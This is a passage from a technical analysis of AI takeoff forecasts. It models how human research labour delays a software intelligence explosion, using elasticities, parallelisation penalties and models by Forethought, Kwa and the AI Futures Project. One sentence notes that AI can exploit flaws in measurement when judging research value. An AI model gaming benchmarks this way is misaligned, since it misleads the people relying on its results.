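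To estimate how much human work is compatible with a tenfold gain in productivity, we can assume that equal steps on Gan's capability index are equal proportional gains in software efficiency, although Gan does not define the index that way. The productivity term is then S^ε. For this term to rise tenfold while software improves a thousandfold, ε must be one third. If labour's elasticity is 0.5, α_H and β can add up to only 0.17. Even with no human work, ideas would have to get harder to find much more slowly than in the main example, where β is 0.4. If the takeoff instead required a millionfold gain in software, α_H and β could add up to 0.33.

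A forecaster could represent a personnel bottleneck in this model by making productivity rise less. If it rose threefold instead of tenfold, takeoff would lengthen from 18 to 23 months. But if they then raised the starting speed to bring takeoff back to 18 months, the faster start would offset the five-month delay, even though the bottleneck was still in the model.

Growing compute also reduces the delay from a constant drag on research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), halving the share of compute used for research extends takeoff by 23%, from 18 to 22.1 months, even though it makes research 29% slower at any given date and level of capability. This is because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. A constant 29% drag from slow human approvals would have the same effect, but a personnel bottleneck usually gets worse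 as the rest of the research speeds up.

### Forethought's simulation with fixed compute

In one version of a "compute-only" projection, AI does all the labour and the amount of compute stays fixed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this version, with AI labour growing in proportion to software. The scenario starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It has no pauses for people to understand what the AI has done, check its safety or assess legal risks.

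Forethought ran the simulation many times, drawing four inputs from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research labour (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Elasticity of research speed to the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

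The initial speed-up comes from having 900 times as much labour. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work. Together, these give a factor of 15. Surveys of AI researchers imply 10 to 28. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 to be conservative.

Progress accelerates after that if r is above 1. Forethought began with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, doubled it because better training also makes AI more capable, and raised it again to 4 to include improvements made after training. It then lowered the figure to 3 because experimental compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines to explore, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen before full automation. Each adjustment is a rough judgement, and the one for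 experimental compute is particularly disputable. If that adjustment were instead the threefold cut Ho and Whitfill proposed, r would end up well below 1, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Forethought guessed that training could become 100 to 1 million times more efficient before it matched human learning, and then improve by a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

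At least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year in 57% of runs and within four months in 41%. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in 18% of runs and within four months in 12%. These figures count overall AI progress, half of which has recently come from compute, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software gains at the usual rate.

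Forethought also tested a version in which companies have to shorten their training runs as progress accelerates, but this hardly changed the results. In another version, automation was phased in over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because this version also used more favourable values for r and the limits of software.

These results give the speed of a takeoff without people, but subtracting them from a slower forecast would not give the delay that people cause. Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months, so at the median it doubles every 11 days once AI does all the labour. It also counts software as having doubled when an improvement is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers, which it estimates happens twice for each doubling of training efficiency. A thousandfold gain in training efficiency would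 therefore take roughly half a year at the median inputs, compared with 2.7 years in the main example on fixed compute. Both projections have AI doing all the labour, so none of this difference comes from people.

A personnel bottleneck can instead be added to Forethought's model. Its median values imply a labour elasticity of 0.3 and a β of 0.25. If people kept more than a sixth of the labour, the elasticity of AI labour would fall below β, and progress would no longer accelerate after the initial jump. A fairly small human role could therefore slow the fastest scenarios considerably.

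### When fixed chips do not mean fixed experiments

A more general constant-compute model lets better software improve both inputs to research. Suppose that software multiplies AI labour by S^a and the number of useful experiments on the same chips by S^b. If AI does all the labour, everything that changes over time is a power of S, and

ε = α·a + ζ·b − β

The main example assumes that a is 1 and b is 0, so better software gives a company more AI researchers but no more experiments. If b is 1 instead, the thousandfold gain takes 1.0 year on fixed compute rather than 2.7. If people do all the labour, the same change cuts the time much more, from 23 years to 3.6. The delay caused by people therefore shrinks from 20 years to 2.6.

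A value of 1 for b is probably too generous if only near-frontier experiments matter. The value of a is even less certain. Discoveries in most fields do not make the researchers themselves more effective, so there are few historical cases to compare it with.

A CES function describes how labour and compute combine at one moment, while the model above describes how the resulting progress changes the inputs available later. A forecaster can use both by putting the CES function inside the growth model. Strong complementarity would then limit an explosion only if one input fell behind. With a and b both at 1, labour and experiments grow at the same rate, so even strict complements would give R = S and the same one-year takeoff. With a fixed human staff, labour would not keep pace with experiments, and under strict complements research input would never rise.

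### Changing only the personnel limit

For a fair comparison, the forecaster first runs the model that includes people, using their best estimate of α_H and a chosen starting growth rate, milestone, β and compute path. They then set α_H to zero, add its previous value to AI labour's elasticity, and run the model again with everything else unchanged. The difference between the two arrival dates is the delay due to personnel. If the compute-only baseline comes from a separate model, the personnel model should reproduce it when α_H is set to zero this way. Otherwise, the two forecasts differ in something besides people.

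Some models need an extra term before they can pass this test. Kwa's smaller model for METR assumes that AI finishes its share of the work so quickly that only human labour can hold research back. The model therefore omits the amount of AI labour, and effective labour would become infinite if AI could do every task. To get a compute-only baseline, a forecaster would have to add AI labour to the model, measured as Kwa does by multiplying compute by software efficiency.

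The table shows how the main example changes if one assumption differs between the two projections. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year unless stated otherwise.

| Mismatch | Takeoff with α_H = 0 | Takeoff with α_H = 0.35 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.0 years |
| Software starts out growing threefold a year without the limit and tenfold with it | 2.3 years | 3.1 years | 0.8 years |
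| Takeoff ends at a thousandfold gain without the limit and a hundredfold gain with it | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | 0.8 years |
| β is 1 without the limit and 0.4 with it | 6.1 years | 3.7 years | −2.4 years |
| Compute grows without the limit and stays fixed with it | 1.8 years | 9.3 years | 7.5 years |
| New chips also run AI researchers without the limit but only run experiments with it | 1.3 years | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |

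A mismatch in β is especially easy to miss because both values in the table are within the range of 0.3 to 1 that Kwa considered plausible. Here the mismatch makes people appear to speed up takeoff by more than two years. Swapping the two values would make people appear to delay it by 8.5 years.

The two projections also need to begin on the same calendar date. After 2029, growth in Kwa's compute path slows to about twofold a year and then declines gradually. Suppose takeoff began a year before this slowdown, and compute doubled every year once the slowdown started. Takeoff would still take 1.8 years in the projection without human work, but with α_H at 0.35 it would take 4.1 years instead of 3.7. The delay would rise from 2.0 to 2.3 years because the longer takeoff extends further into the slowdown.

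Using the same starting growth rate makes sense when two forecasters agree about how fast AI is progressing today but disagree about how much people will limit it later. It is less suitable for estimating the effect of removing a limit that already slows a company's research, because progress would jump immediately and that jump would be part of the limit's effect. If removing the limit due to people in the main example made software progress eight times as fast on the first day, as in Forethought's median case, takeoff would last less than four months instead of 1.8 years. The delay due to people would then be 3.4 years, with about a year and a half of that coming from the initial jump.

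## Testing the assumption that elasticities sum to one

The elasticities in the main example, 0.55 for labour (α) and 0.45 for compute (ζ), sum to 1. This assumption of constant returns is convenient but may be wrong.

### The case for constant returns

The usual argument for constant returns is the replication argument. A company that builds a second factory, identical to the first and with equally good workers, can make at least twice as many goods. By the same reasoning, a company that copies its laboratory, with all its researchers and chips, should be able to do twice as much research.

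*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why the argument is weaker for research. If the second laboratory repeats the first one's experiments, it discovers the same things, and a second description of the same algorithm is almost worthless. The company gets twice the progress only if it can find different, equally useful work for the second laboratory and then combine the results.

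A second laboratory may easily add as much progress as the first if a company has many more good ideas than it can test. If the company has 100 promising experiments and can run only ten, the second laboratory can run the next ten, which would be almost as useful. The two laboratories could also pool their chips for an experiment too large for either one, which would push the sum of the elasticities above 1.

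A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same difficulty twice. Two laboratories use up the easy ideas sooner than one, but the difficulty exponent (β) already accounts for that. An elasticity sum below 1 has to come from diminishing returns to doing more research at the same time.

### Duplicated work, waiting and missing inputs

Large groups of researchers duplicate each other's work and take time to coordinate. AIs should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. But they tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

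Some work also has to happen in sequence. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, so more chips allow more runs in parallel but don't make any single run much shorter. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading model's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower in its forecasts. One of its forecasters also sets a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of simulations, in case the forecasting model omits other sequential steps.

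Lower elasticities represent this kind of waiting poorly, because even with a sum of 0.8, enough people and chips could make research arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds that implausible, since no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. In Trammell's model, effective research input is the smaller of the inputs a company has and the amount it can use in parallel with its current methods. Below that limit the elasticities could sum to nearly 1, but at the limit they sum to zero because extra people and chips add nothing.

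The limit rises as methods for dividing and combining work improve. If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the usual models still apply. If it rises more slowly than inputs but faster than the technology, progress can still explode, but later. If it only keeps pace with the technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of inputs has usually constrained research more than this limit has, so a sum estimated from past research could be right today and too high during takeoff.

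Missing inputs can lower the sum too. Suppose research also needs new data, D, and has constant returns to all three inputs:

R = L^α · C^ζ · D^δ, where α + ζ + δ = 1

If δ is 0.2 and the supply of data stays fixed, doubling labour and compute multiplies research input (R) by only 2^0.8, or 1.74. Two laboratories can share the data they already have, so the shortfall matters only for progress that requires new data.

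If data instead grows in proportion to software efficiency, the missing term becomes S^δ and offsets part of β. A forecaster could then leave data out and still get the right answer by lowering β by 0.2. The AI Futures Model similarly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make timelines a bit longer, at least where AI-generated data is a poor substitute for real data.

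### Parallelisation penalties

Forecasters usually represent duplicated work with a parallelisation penalty, an exponent λ between 0 and 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* first combines labour and compute with constant returns and then applies the penalty to the result. In Cobb-Douglas form, with a as labour's share, this is

R = (L^a · C^(1−a))^λ

The elasticities α = λ·a and ζ = λ·(1 − a) add up to λ. Kwa's smaller model for METR draws this sum from a range of 0.8 to 1, so doubling both inputs makes research between 1.74 and 2 times as fast. Kwa describes the model's parameter values as educated guesses based on other forecasting models and asking around.

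The AI Futures Model penalises coding labour and experiment compute separately. It takes roughly the square root of parallel coding labour, so four times as many coders are worth the same as the original coders working twice as fast. It raises experiment compute to a power of about 0.65. Doubling both inputs therefore multiplies the volume of experiments by only 1.4 to 1.6, which is less than Kwa's range allows. The model then multiplies that volume by research taste, to which neither penalty applies.

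Forethought's main equations apply the penalty λ to labour and compute together, while its estimate of the initial speed-up from AI applies λ only to the number of researchers. At its median values of 0.5 for a and 0.6 for λ, the elasticities sum to 0.6 in the first version and 0.8 in the second. With compute fixed, the number of researchers has an elasticity of 0.3 either way. But anyone who adapts the model to growing compute has to choose between a compute elasticity of 0.3 and one of 0.5.

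A constant penalty for working in parallel is unlikely to be right across a whole takeoff. With an exponent of 0.4 on the number of researchers, 1,000 researchers get as much done as 100 working 2.5 times as fast. That is believable, but the same exponent implies that a single researcher working 16 times as fast could match all 1,000, which is implausible.

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be done in parallel. One test would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

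### The main example with a sum of 0.8

Multiplying both elasticities in the main example by 0.8 gives an α of 0.44 and a ζ of 0.36. β stays at 0.4, and compute grows 2.6-fold a year. Software efficiency still starts out growing fivefold a year, so the change affects only later growth.

If the elasticities sum to less than one, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency takes 2.4 years instead of 1.8 when AI does all the labour, and 6.4 years instead of 5.6 when a fixed number of people do it all. The delay due to people rises only from 3.8 to 4.0 years, because the lower sum slows both projections by similar amounts.

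The two projections slow down for different reasons. Without a personnel limit, both AI labour and new chips contribute less, and α is now only slightly above β, so the feedback loop barely accelerates. With a frozen human staff, the labour term stays at 1 regardless of its exponent, so the whole slowdown comes from the lower elasticity of compute. On fixed compute, the frozen-staff projection would take 23 years with either sum of elasticities.

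If the penalty applies to labour alone and AI labour grows only in number, the square-root rule would cut AI labour's elasticity in the main example from 0.55 to 0.275. The projection without a personnel limit would take 3.2 years, while the frozen-staff projection would stay at 5.6. The personnel limit would therefore delay takeoff by 2.4 years instead of 3.8. This calculation may understate AI's contribution, because better software can also make each AI researcher faster or more able.

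### Varying the split and the sum

Constant returns also make sensitivity tests hard to interpret. If α and ζ must add up to 1, raising labour's weight lowers compute's, so a forecaster who varies α can't isolate the effect of either weight.

The forecaster should instead vary the total elasticity and labour's share of it separately. The table does this for the main example with growing compute and β at 0.4. The delays are calculated from the unrounded times.

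| Labour's share | Sum | No personnel limit | Frozen human staff | Delay due to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 | 2.3 years | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 55% | 1 | 1.8 years | 5.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 75% | 1 | 1.4 years | 7.8 years | 6.5 years |
| 35% | 0.8 | 2.9 years | 5.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 55% | 0.8 | 2.4 years | 6.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 75% | 0.8 | 1.9 years | 8.8 years | 6.9 years |

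The delay depends far more on how the elasticities are split between labour and compute than on their sum. Raising labour's share from 35% to 75% roughly triples the delay, while lowering the sum from 1 to 0.8 adds less than half a year.

In the top three rows, the frozen-staff takeoff lengthens from 4.4 to 7.8 years as labour's share rises. All of that increase comes from compute mattering less, so it isn't evidence that frozen labour does more harm when labour matters more. If ζ stayed at 0.45 while α rose from 0.35 to 0.75, the frozen-staff takeoff would last 5.6 years throughout, and the delay would rise only from 2.9 to 4.3 years. However, the sum of the elasticities also rises in that test, from 0.8 to 1.2, which complicates the comparison.

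Kwa draws labour's share and the sum separately, and finds that the share has only a modest effect on when AI automates 99% of AI research. Kwa explains that labour, through automation, and compute are both growing quickly, so it matters less which has the larger weight. The share still matters for a personnel bottleneck. In the table, it changes the takeoff without a personnel limit by about a year, but the delay by more than four years.

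### Fitting β to past growth

The reruns keep β at 0.4 whatever the sum. A forecaster who estimates β from history can't do that, because the elasticities affect the estimate. If growth has been steady, β is the growth rate of research input divided by that of software, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI:

β = (α·g_L + ζ·g_C) / g_S

Let g_L, g_C and g_S be the continuous growth rates of people, compute and software efficiency. Kwa puts growth over the next few years at twofold a year for staff and 2.6-fold a year for compute, and the growth of software efficiency in January 2026 at fivefold a year. If these rates also describe the recent past, g_L is 0.69, g_C is 0.96 and g_S is 1.61. The main example's elasticities, which sum to 1, then give a β of 0.50. Scaling them to sum to 0.8 gives a β of 0.40, so the main example's β fits these growth rates better with a sum of 0.8 than with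 a sum of 1.

Scaling α and ζ together now scales β by the same factor. The ratio α/β, which decides whether progress accelerates when AI does all the labour and compute is fixed, stays the same:

α/β = g_S / (g_L + (ζ/α)·g_C)

Only the split, ζ/α, appears in this formula. The table shows the results when β is fitted to the same growth rates in every row. The takeoff times again assume that compute grows.

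| Labour's share | Sum | Fitted β | α/β | No personnel limit | Frozen human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 2.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 55% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 33% | 1 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.1 years | 5.4 years |
| 33% | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |

When β is fitted, the sum of the elasticities hardly matters. A lower sum shortens the frozen-staff takeoff slightly, because the fitted β falls with it. The split between labour and compute matters much more, because at these growth rates progress accelerates on fixed compute only if labour's share is above about 51%. Greenblatt's 55% is just above that threshold, while the one third that Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's budget is below it.

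Tadepalli uses the same cancellation. When research effort and technology grow at constant rates, the parallelisation penalty drops out, and the returns to efficiency research become a ratio of two observable growth rates. The baseline growth rates are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff, which gives a ratio of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. Tadepalli also collects other published estimates of returns to software research, with central values ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

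Tadepalli's ratio leaves out compute for experiments. Including it, with Greenblatt's weights and compute growing 2.6-fold a year, would lower the ratio from 1.07 to 0.56. So even if we don't need to know the sum of the elasticities, we still need to know how it is split between labor and compute.

The growth rate of software efficiency is also very uncertain. Tadepalli's range runs from 0.42 to 2.02 a year, and α/β is proportional to this rate. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 11% for learning how fast research staff grew.

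The fitted β also assumes steady growth. If software progress was accelerating, research input was growing faster than needed to offset rising difficulty, and the formula overestimates β. For example, if the growth rate of software doubled over three years while averaging 1.61, the correct β in the first row of the table would be about 0.36 instead of 0.50. Counting only people as labour underestimates β in recent data, because AI has been adding to the workforce.

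Kwa draws β independently, from 0.3 to 1. If growth had been steady, Kwa's growth rates and ranges for the split and the sum would imply values between 0.43 and 0.57. The wider range is a reasonable allowance for errors in the growth rates, but it includes parameter combinations that don't fit the model's stated starting point.

History is less useful for estimating the sum itself. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) models AI research with exponents that must sum to 1. It takes compute's exponent, 0.20, from spending shares in research and development organisations. Because computing resources doubled about every two years, this exponent alone would double output about every ten years, which matches the long-run growth of AI papers and patents. That leaves so little growth for labour to explain that a labour exponent of 0.6 might fit the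 papers and patents about as well as 0.8. Benchmark performance grew faster, doubling every two and a half to three years.

### Returns to scale in the whole economy

Economists ask a related question about explosive growth in the whole economy. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) studies what happens if AI can replace human workers. Output could then be invested to increase the supply of labour as well as capital.

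In the model, growth becomes explosive if r + d > 1. Here r is the return to research. The model uses a value of 0.32, from an estimate for US productivity, so each doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. The other term, d, is the returns to scale in producing goods. It equals 1 if doubling all the inputs that investment can increase exactly doubles output at a given level of technology.

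The replication argument gives a d of 1, well above the 0.68 needed for explosive growth. Even without that argument, d is high enough if doubling the inputs raises output by at least 60%. If investment could increase only capital, and capital had the 0.3 exponent used elsewhere, r + d would be 0.62 and growth would not explode. Automation raises d by letting investment increase labour too.

The result depends on the assumption that better technology multiplies the output of all other inputs. A more general condition that drops this assumption guarantees an explosion only if r is above 0.5, so 0.32 is too low.

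*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the economy to AI research more directly by including feedback between research in different sectors and from higher output to research funding. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

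Neither condition sets a minimum for α + ζ. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, economic growth funds more of every input, while in the small model better software adds AI labour but no chips. With a labour share of one third and a sum of 0.8, α is 0.27. If β is 0.4, progress on fixed compute would then slow down, even though the sum is well above 0.68.

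## Checking the result against published forecasts

In the small model, requiring people for 64% of research labour delays a thousandfold software gain by two years when compute grows 2.6-fold a year. Few published forecasts include an option to turn the need for people on or off. Some are simple enough to recalculate both ways, and others show which assumptions affect the date more.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

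Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development. Kwa built it as a simpler and deliberately more conservative alternative to the AI Futures Model, cutting 33 parameters to eight. It consists of two equations:

growth rate of S = [L / (1 − f)]^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C · S / E)^v

The first is the small model's growth equation with a different labour term. L counts only people, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people. As in Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI, only the human tasks limit effective labour.

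The second equation determines how fast AI takes over tasks. C · S is effective compute, E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and the exponent v is the speed of automation. Kwa expects that raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so people always do some of the work.

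In January 2026, AI can do between a quarter and a half of the tasks, and software efficiency is growing fivefold a year. Kwa uses ranges of 12% to 35% for labour's share, 0.8 to 1 for the sum of the elasticities, and 0.3 to 1 for β. The number of staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute growth slows from 2.6-fold to about twofold a year and keeps slowing from 2030.

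The median date for 99% automation is mid to late 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Kwa's overall uncertainty is wider than the spread of the simulations, which reflects only uncertainty in the eight inputs. A backtest would not help much, because AI automated little research before 2025.

Kwa found that β and the speed of automation had the largest effects on the date. Even with β at 0.9, the median moved only to 2034. Slow automation alone would move the median to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation took more than 37 times as much effective compute.

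### Why labour's share hardly moves the date

Solving Kwa's equations with every input in the middle of its range shows why those two inputs dominate. AI then starts out able to do 37.5% of the tasks and reaches 99% in early 2033, a few months after Kwa's median. Effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold to reach 99%, but this figure depends on the speed of automation. It ranges from about 2,000-fold at the fast end of Kwa's range for that speed to two-billion-fold at the slow end.

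The difficulty exponent, β, determines how much more research each gain takes as software improves. By early 2033 in this central case, software is about 7,400 times as efficient as in January 2026. With β at 0.65, each proportional gain then takes 330 times as much research as it did in January 2026. At the same level of software, it would take 15 times as much with β at 0.3 and 7,400 times as much with β at 1.

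Labour's share matters less because labour and compute grow by similar amounts. Compute rises about 280-fold by early 2033. The workforce grows 12-fold and concentrates on about a sixtieth of the original tasks, so effective labour rises about 740-fold. Research input therefore grows by a factor in the hundreds whether labour or compute has the larger weight.

People still matter to the result. In Kwa's model, labour keeps pace with compute only because AI keeps taking over tasks. The next table shows results for different sources of labour, and also for the 55% labour share in Greenblatt's formula. Where AI replaces people completely, AI labour grows in proportion to effective compute. Every version starts at the same speed and ends when effective compute has grown two-million-fold.

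| Source of research labour | Years from January 2026, labour's share 23.5% | Years from January 2026, labour's share 55% |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all of it | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| People do what AI cannot, as Kwa assumes | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Fixed human staff, no further automation | 8.4 | 10.4 |

The middle row reproduces Kwa's result. More than doubling labour's share changes the date by only about four months. But the gap between the top and bottom rows grows from 2.7 years to 7.0. A sensitivity test that varies labour's share but keeps Kwa's staffing and automation assumptions fixed will not show this wider gap.

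With labour's share at 55%, reaching the milestone takes about three times as long with a fixed staff as with AI doing all the work, the same ratio as in the small model. The delay in years is longer than in the small model because Kwa's milestone is further away, β is higher and compute growth slows after 2029.

With Kwa's own weights, even strict personnel limits delay the milestone only slightly. Freezing the number of staff in January 2026, while AI continues to take over tasks, delays it by six months. If a company instead kept hiring but never let AI do more than 90% of the tasks, it would reach the same effective compute four months later. These forecasts depend mostly on compute growth. If compute stopped growing in January 2026, the milestone would be about two centuries away.

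A reader of Kwa's work generalised the model to include bottlenecks and found that they delayed the date by perhaps two years. The reader had expected a much larger effect, since economists usually treat bottlenecks as crucial, but the shape of the automation curve and the pace of compute growth mattered more. This fits the calculation above, in which the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by less than a factor of three over seven years. When the ratio changes so little, a CES function with mild complements would give nearly the same date as Cobb-Douglas.

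The starting level of automation may be a bigger source of error. In this model, researcher uplift equals 1/(1 − f), so Kwa's range for January 2026 implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Kwa later estimated about 2.5 for the spring. Restarting the central case in April 2026 with that uplift, and with software still growing fivefold a year, brings 99% automation forward to late 2031. Restarting it in October with Ajeya Cotra's guess of a tenfold uplift brings it forward to the summer of 2029. At Kwa's weights, disagreement about how much AI helps researchers today therefore shifts this forecast more than any of the personnel limits does.

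Kwa does not present the model as a forecast of takeoff. The model has no separate term for research taste, so it cannot represent AI that makes far more progress per experiment than people do. If that happens, the period after 99% automation could be much shorter than the equations imply.

### Slow judgment and scarce people

A November 2026 forecast focuses on research taste. The forum writer ronbodkin, with help from Claude Fable 5.2, adapted the AI Futures Project's latest model by dividing research into three steps. Researchers first run small experiments, and their judgment determines how good the results are. They then run the best idea at full scale, where only part of the gain carries over. Finally, the measured improvement has to produce something of real value, such as a better model, and the link between the two can also be weak.

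The second and third steps need different kinds of taste. A company can check whether a small result carries over to a large training run, so it can train AI to predict this. It is harder to check whether a benchmark gain has real value, because AI can exploit flaws in the measurement and the real test may come only when people use the product. In the baseline, a year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's taste by 3 standard deviations for the second step but by only 0.5 for the third.

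The milestone is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, which the AI Futures Project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. It arrives in February 2029 in the baseline. If AI's judgment of real value also improves by 3 standard deviations a year, it arrives in June 2027, a month before the AI Futures Project's median forecast. The model assumes compute grows 2.8-fold a year, regardless of AI progress.

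The 20-month difference comes from how fast AI's judgment improves, which is the only thing that changes between the two versions of the model. Both versions include the time researchers spend on implementation, judging experiments and overseeing agents, so the difference is not a delay caused by people. Neither date includes a requirement for human accountability, which ronbodkin treats separately as extra work for researchers whose company has deliberately slowed, or paced, its development.

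Slow improvement in AI judgment can still create a personnel bottleneck. While AI is bad at judging the real value of research, people have to do more of the judging, and there are only so many of them. Separating this from the direct effect of bad judgment would take four runs, combining fast or slow improvement in judgment with limited or unlimited researcher hours. If most of the delay from slow improvement disappeared with unlimited hours, hiring could shorten takeoff. If the delay stayed the same, the problem would be that neither people nor AI could tell quickly enough which research was valuable.

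The resulting dates alone could not distinguish the two explanations, because a human-only elasticity of about 0.31 also delays the milestone by 20 months in the small model with growing compute. That elasticity would mean that people do 56% of research labour throughout takeoff.

There is some evidence that the two kinds of taste improve at different speeds. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI designs experiments and draws conclusions from them when someone else has chosen the problem. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks resembling frontier AI research. The same coding agent carries out every experiment, so differences in coding skill do not affect the result. Taste is measured in terms of compute, so a model has twice the taste of an expert if it reaches the expert's score with half as much experimental compute.

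Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used their best attempt at each task as the baseline. The strongest of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the experts' taste (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. By this measure, the taste of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. However, their final performance on the tasks shows no such acceleration.

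This kind of taste works like additional compute. In Greenblatt's formula, 2.3 times the experimental compute multiplies research input by about 1.45. If taste kept doubling every three months for a year, the 16-fold gain would multiply research input by another 3.5. A company that required people to choose every experiment would lose that gain. The small model would understate the delay because it treats human work only as a quantity of labour.

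Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, then kept 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were clear. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, a model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

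Together, the benchmarks support ronbodkin's distinction between tasks with quick feedback and tasks without it. But they don't show that one kind of taste improves six times as fast as the other, and the February 2029 forecast depends on that ratio. Baig and colleagues also tested proposals for safety research, which may be harder to judge than proposals for making models more capable.

### The AI Futures Project's revised dates

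In the AI Futures Model, coding tasks are fairly strong complements at first, with a median elasticity of substitution of about one third, so the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. The automation curve levels off at 105% by default rather than 100%, so AI can eventually do every coding task, and people stop limiting the supply of code. Research taste drives the next phase. The ceiling caused by fixed human labour disappears before takeoff ends, whereas Kwa's ceiling never does.

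*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave each author's forecast of when an Automated Coder would arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The uncertainty was much larger than these differences, with Lifland's 80% range running from June 2027 to October 2070.

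The forecasters had previously relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Their preferred method now extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

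The starting value also matters a lot. With the same doubling time, an uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff that April, would give September 2027, while an uplift of 1.5 would give October 2028. Anthropic's surveys also suggested a much shorter doubling time of about two months, which Lifland and colleagues raised to three and a half months because the newest model was above the company's long-term trend.

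The extrapolation assumes that no personnel limit will stop the trend. Under Amdahl's law, a 20-fold uplift is possible only if people do less than 5% of the original coding work. If people kept a tenth of that work, uplift could not exceed 10-fold, even if the trend had held until then. With the AI Futures Model's median value for substitution between coding tasks, people could keep up to about 14%, though getting close to a 20-fold uplift at that share would take a vast amount of AI labour.

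Uplift may also be a poor guide to progress. Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could worsen the slowdown if researchers everywhere use similar models and their ideas become more alike.

The forecasts changed sharply in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance in August. That speed-up put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August they had judged that AI was progressing only 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted.

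They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65%.

Several simple extrapolations give similar dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028. Neither includes further acceleration from automation, so Lifland and colleagues also ran their full model and kept only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, and it was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

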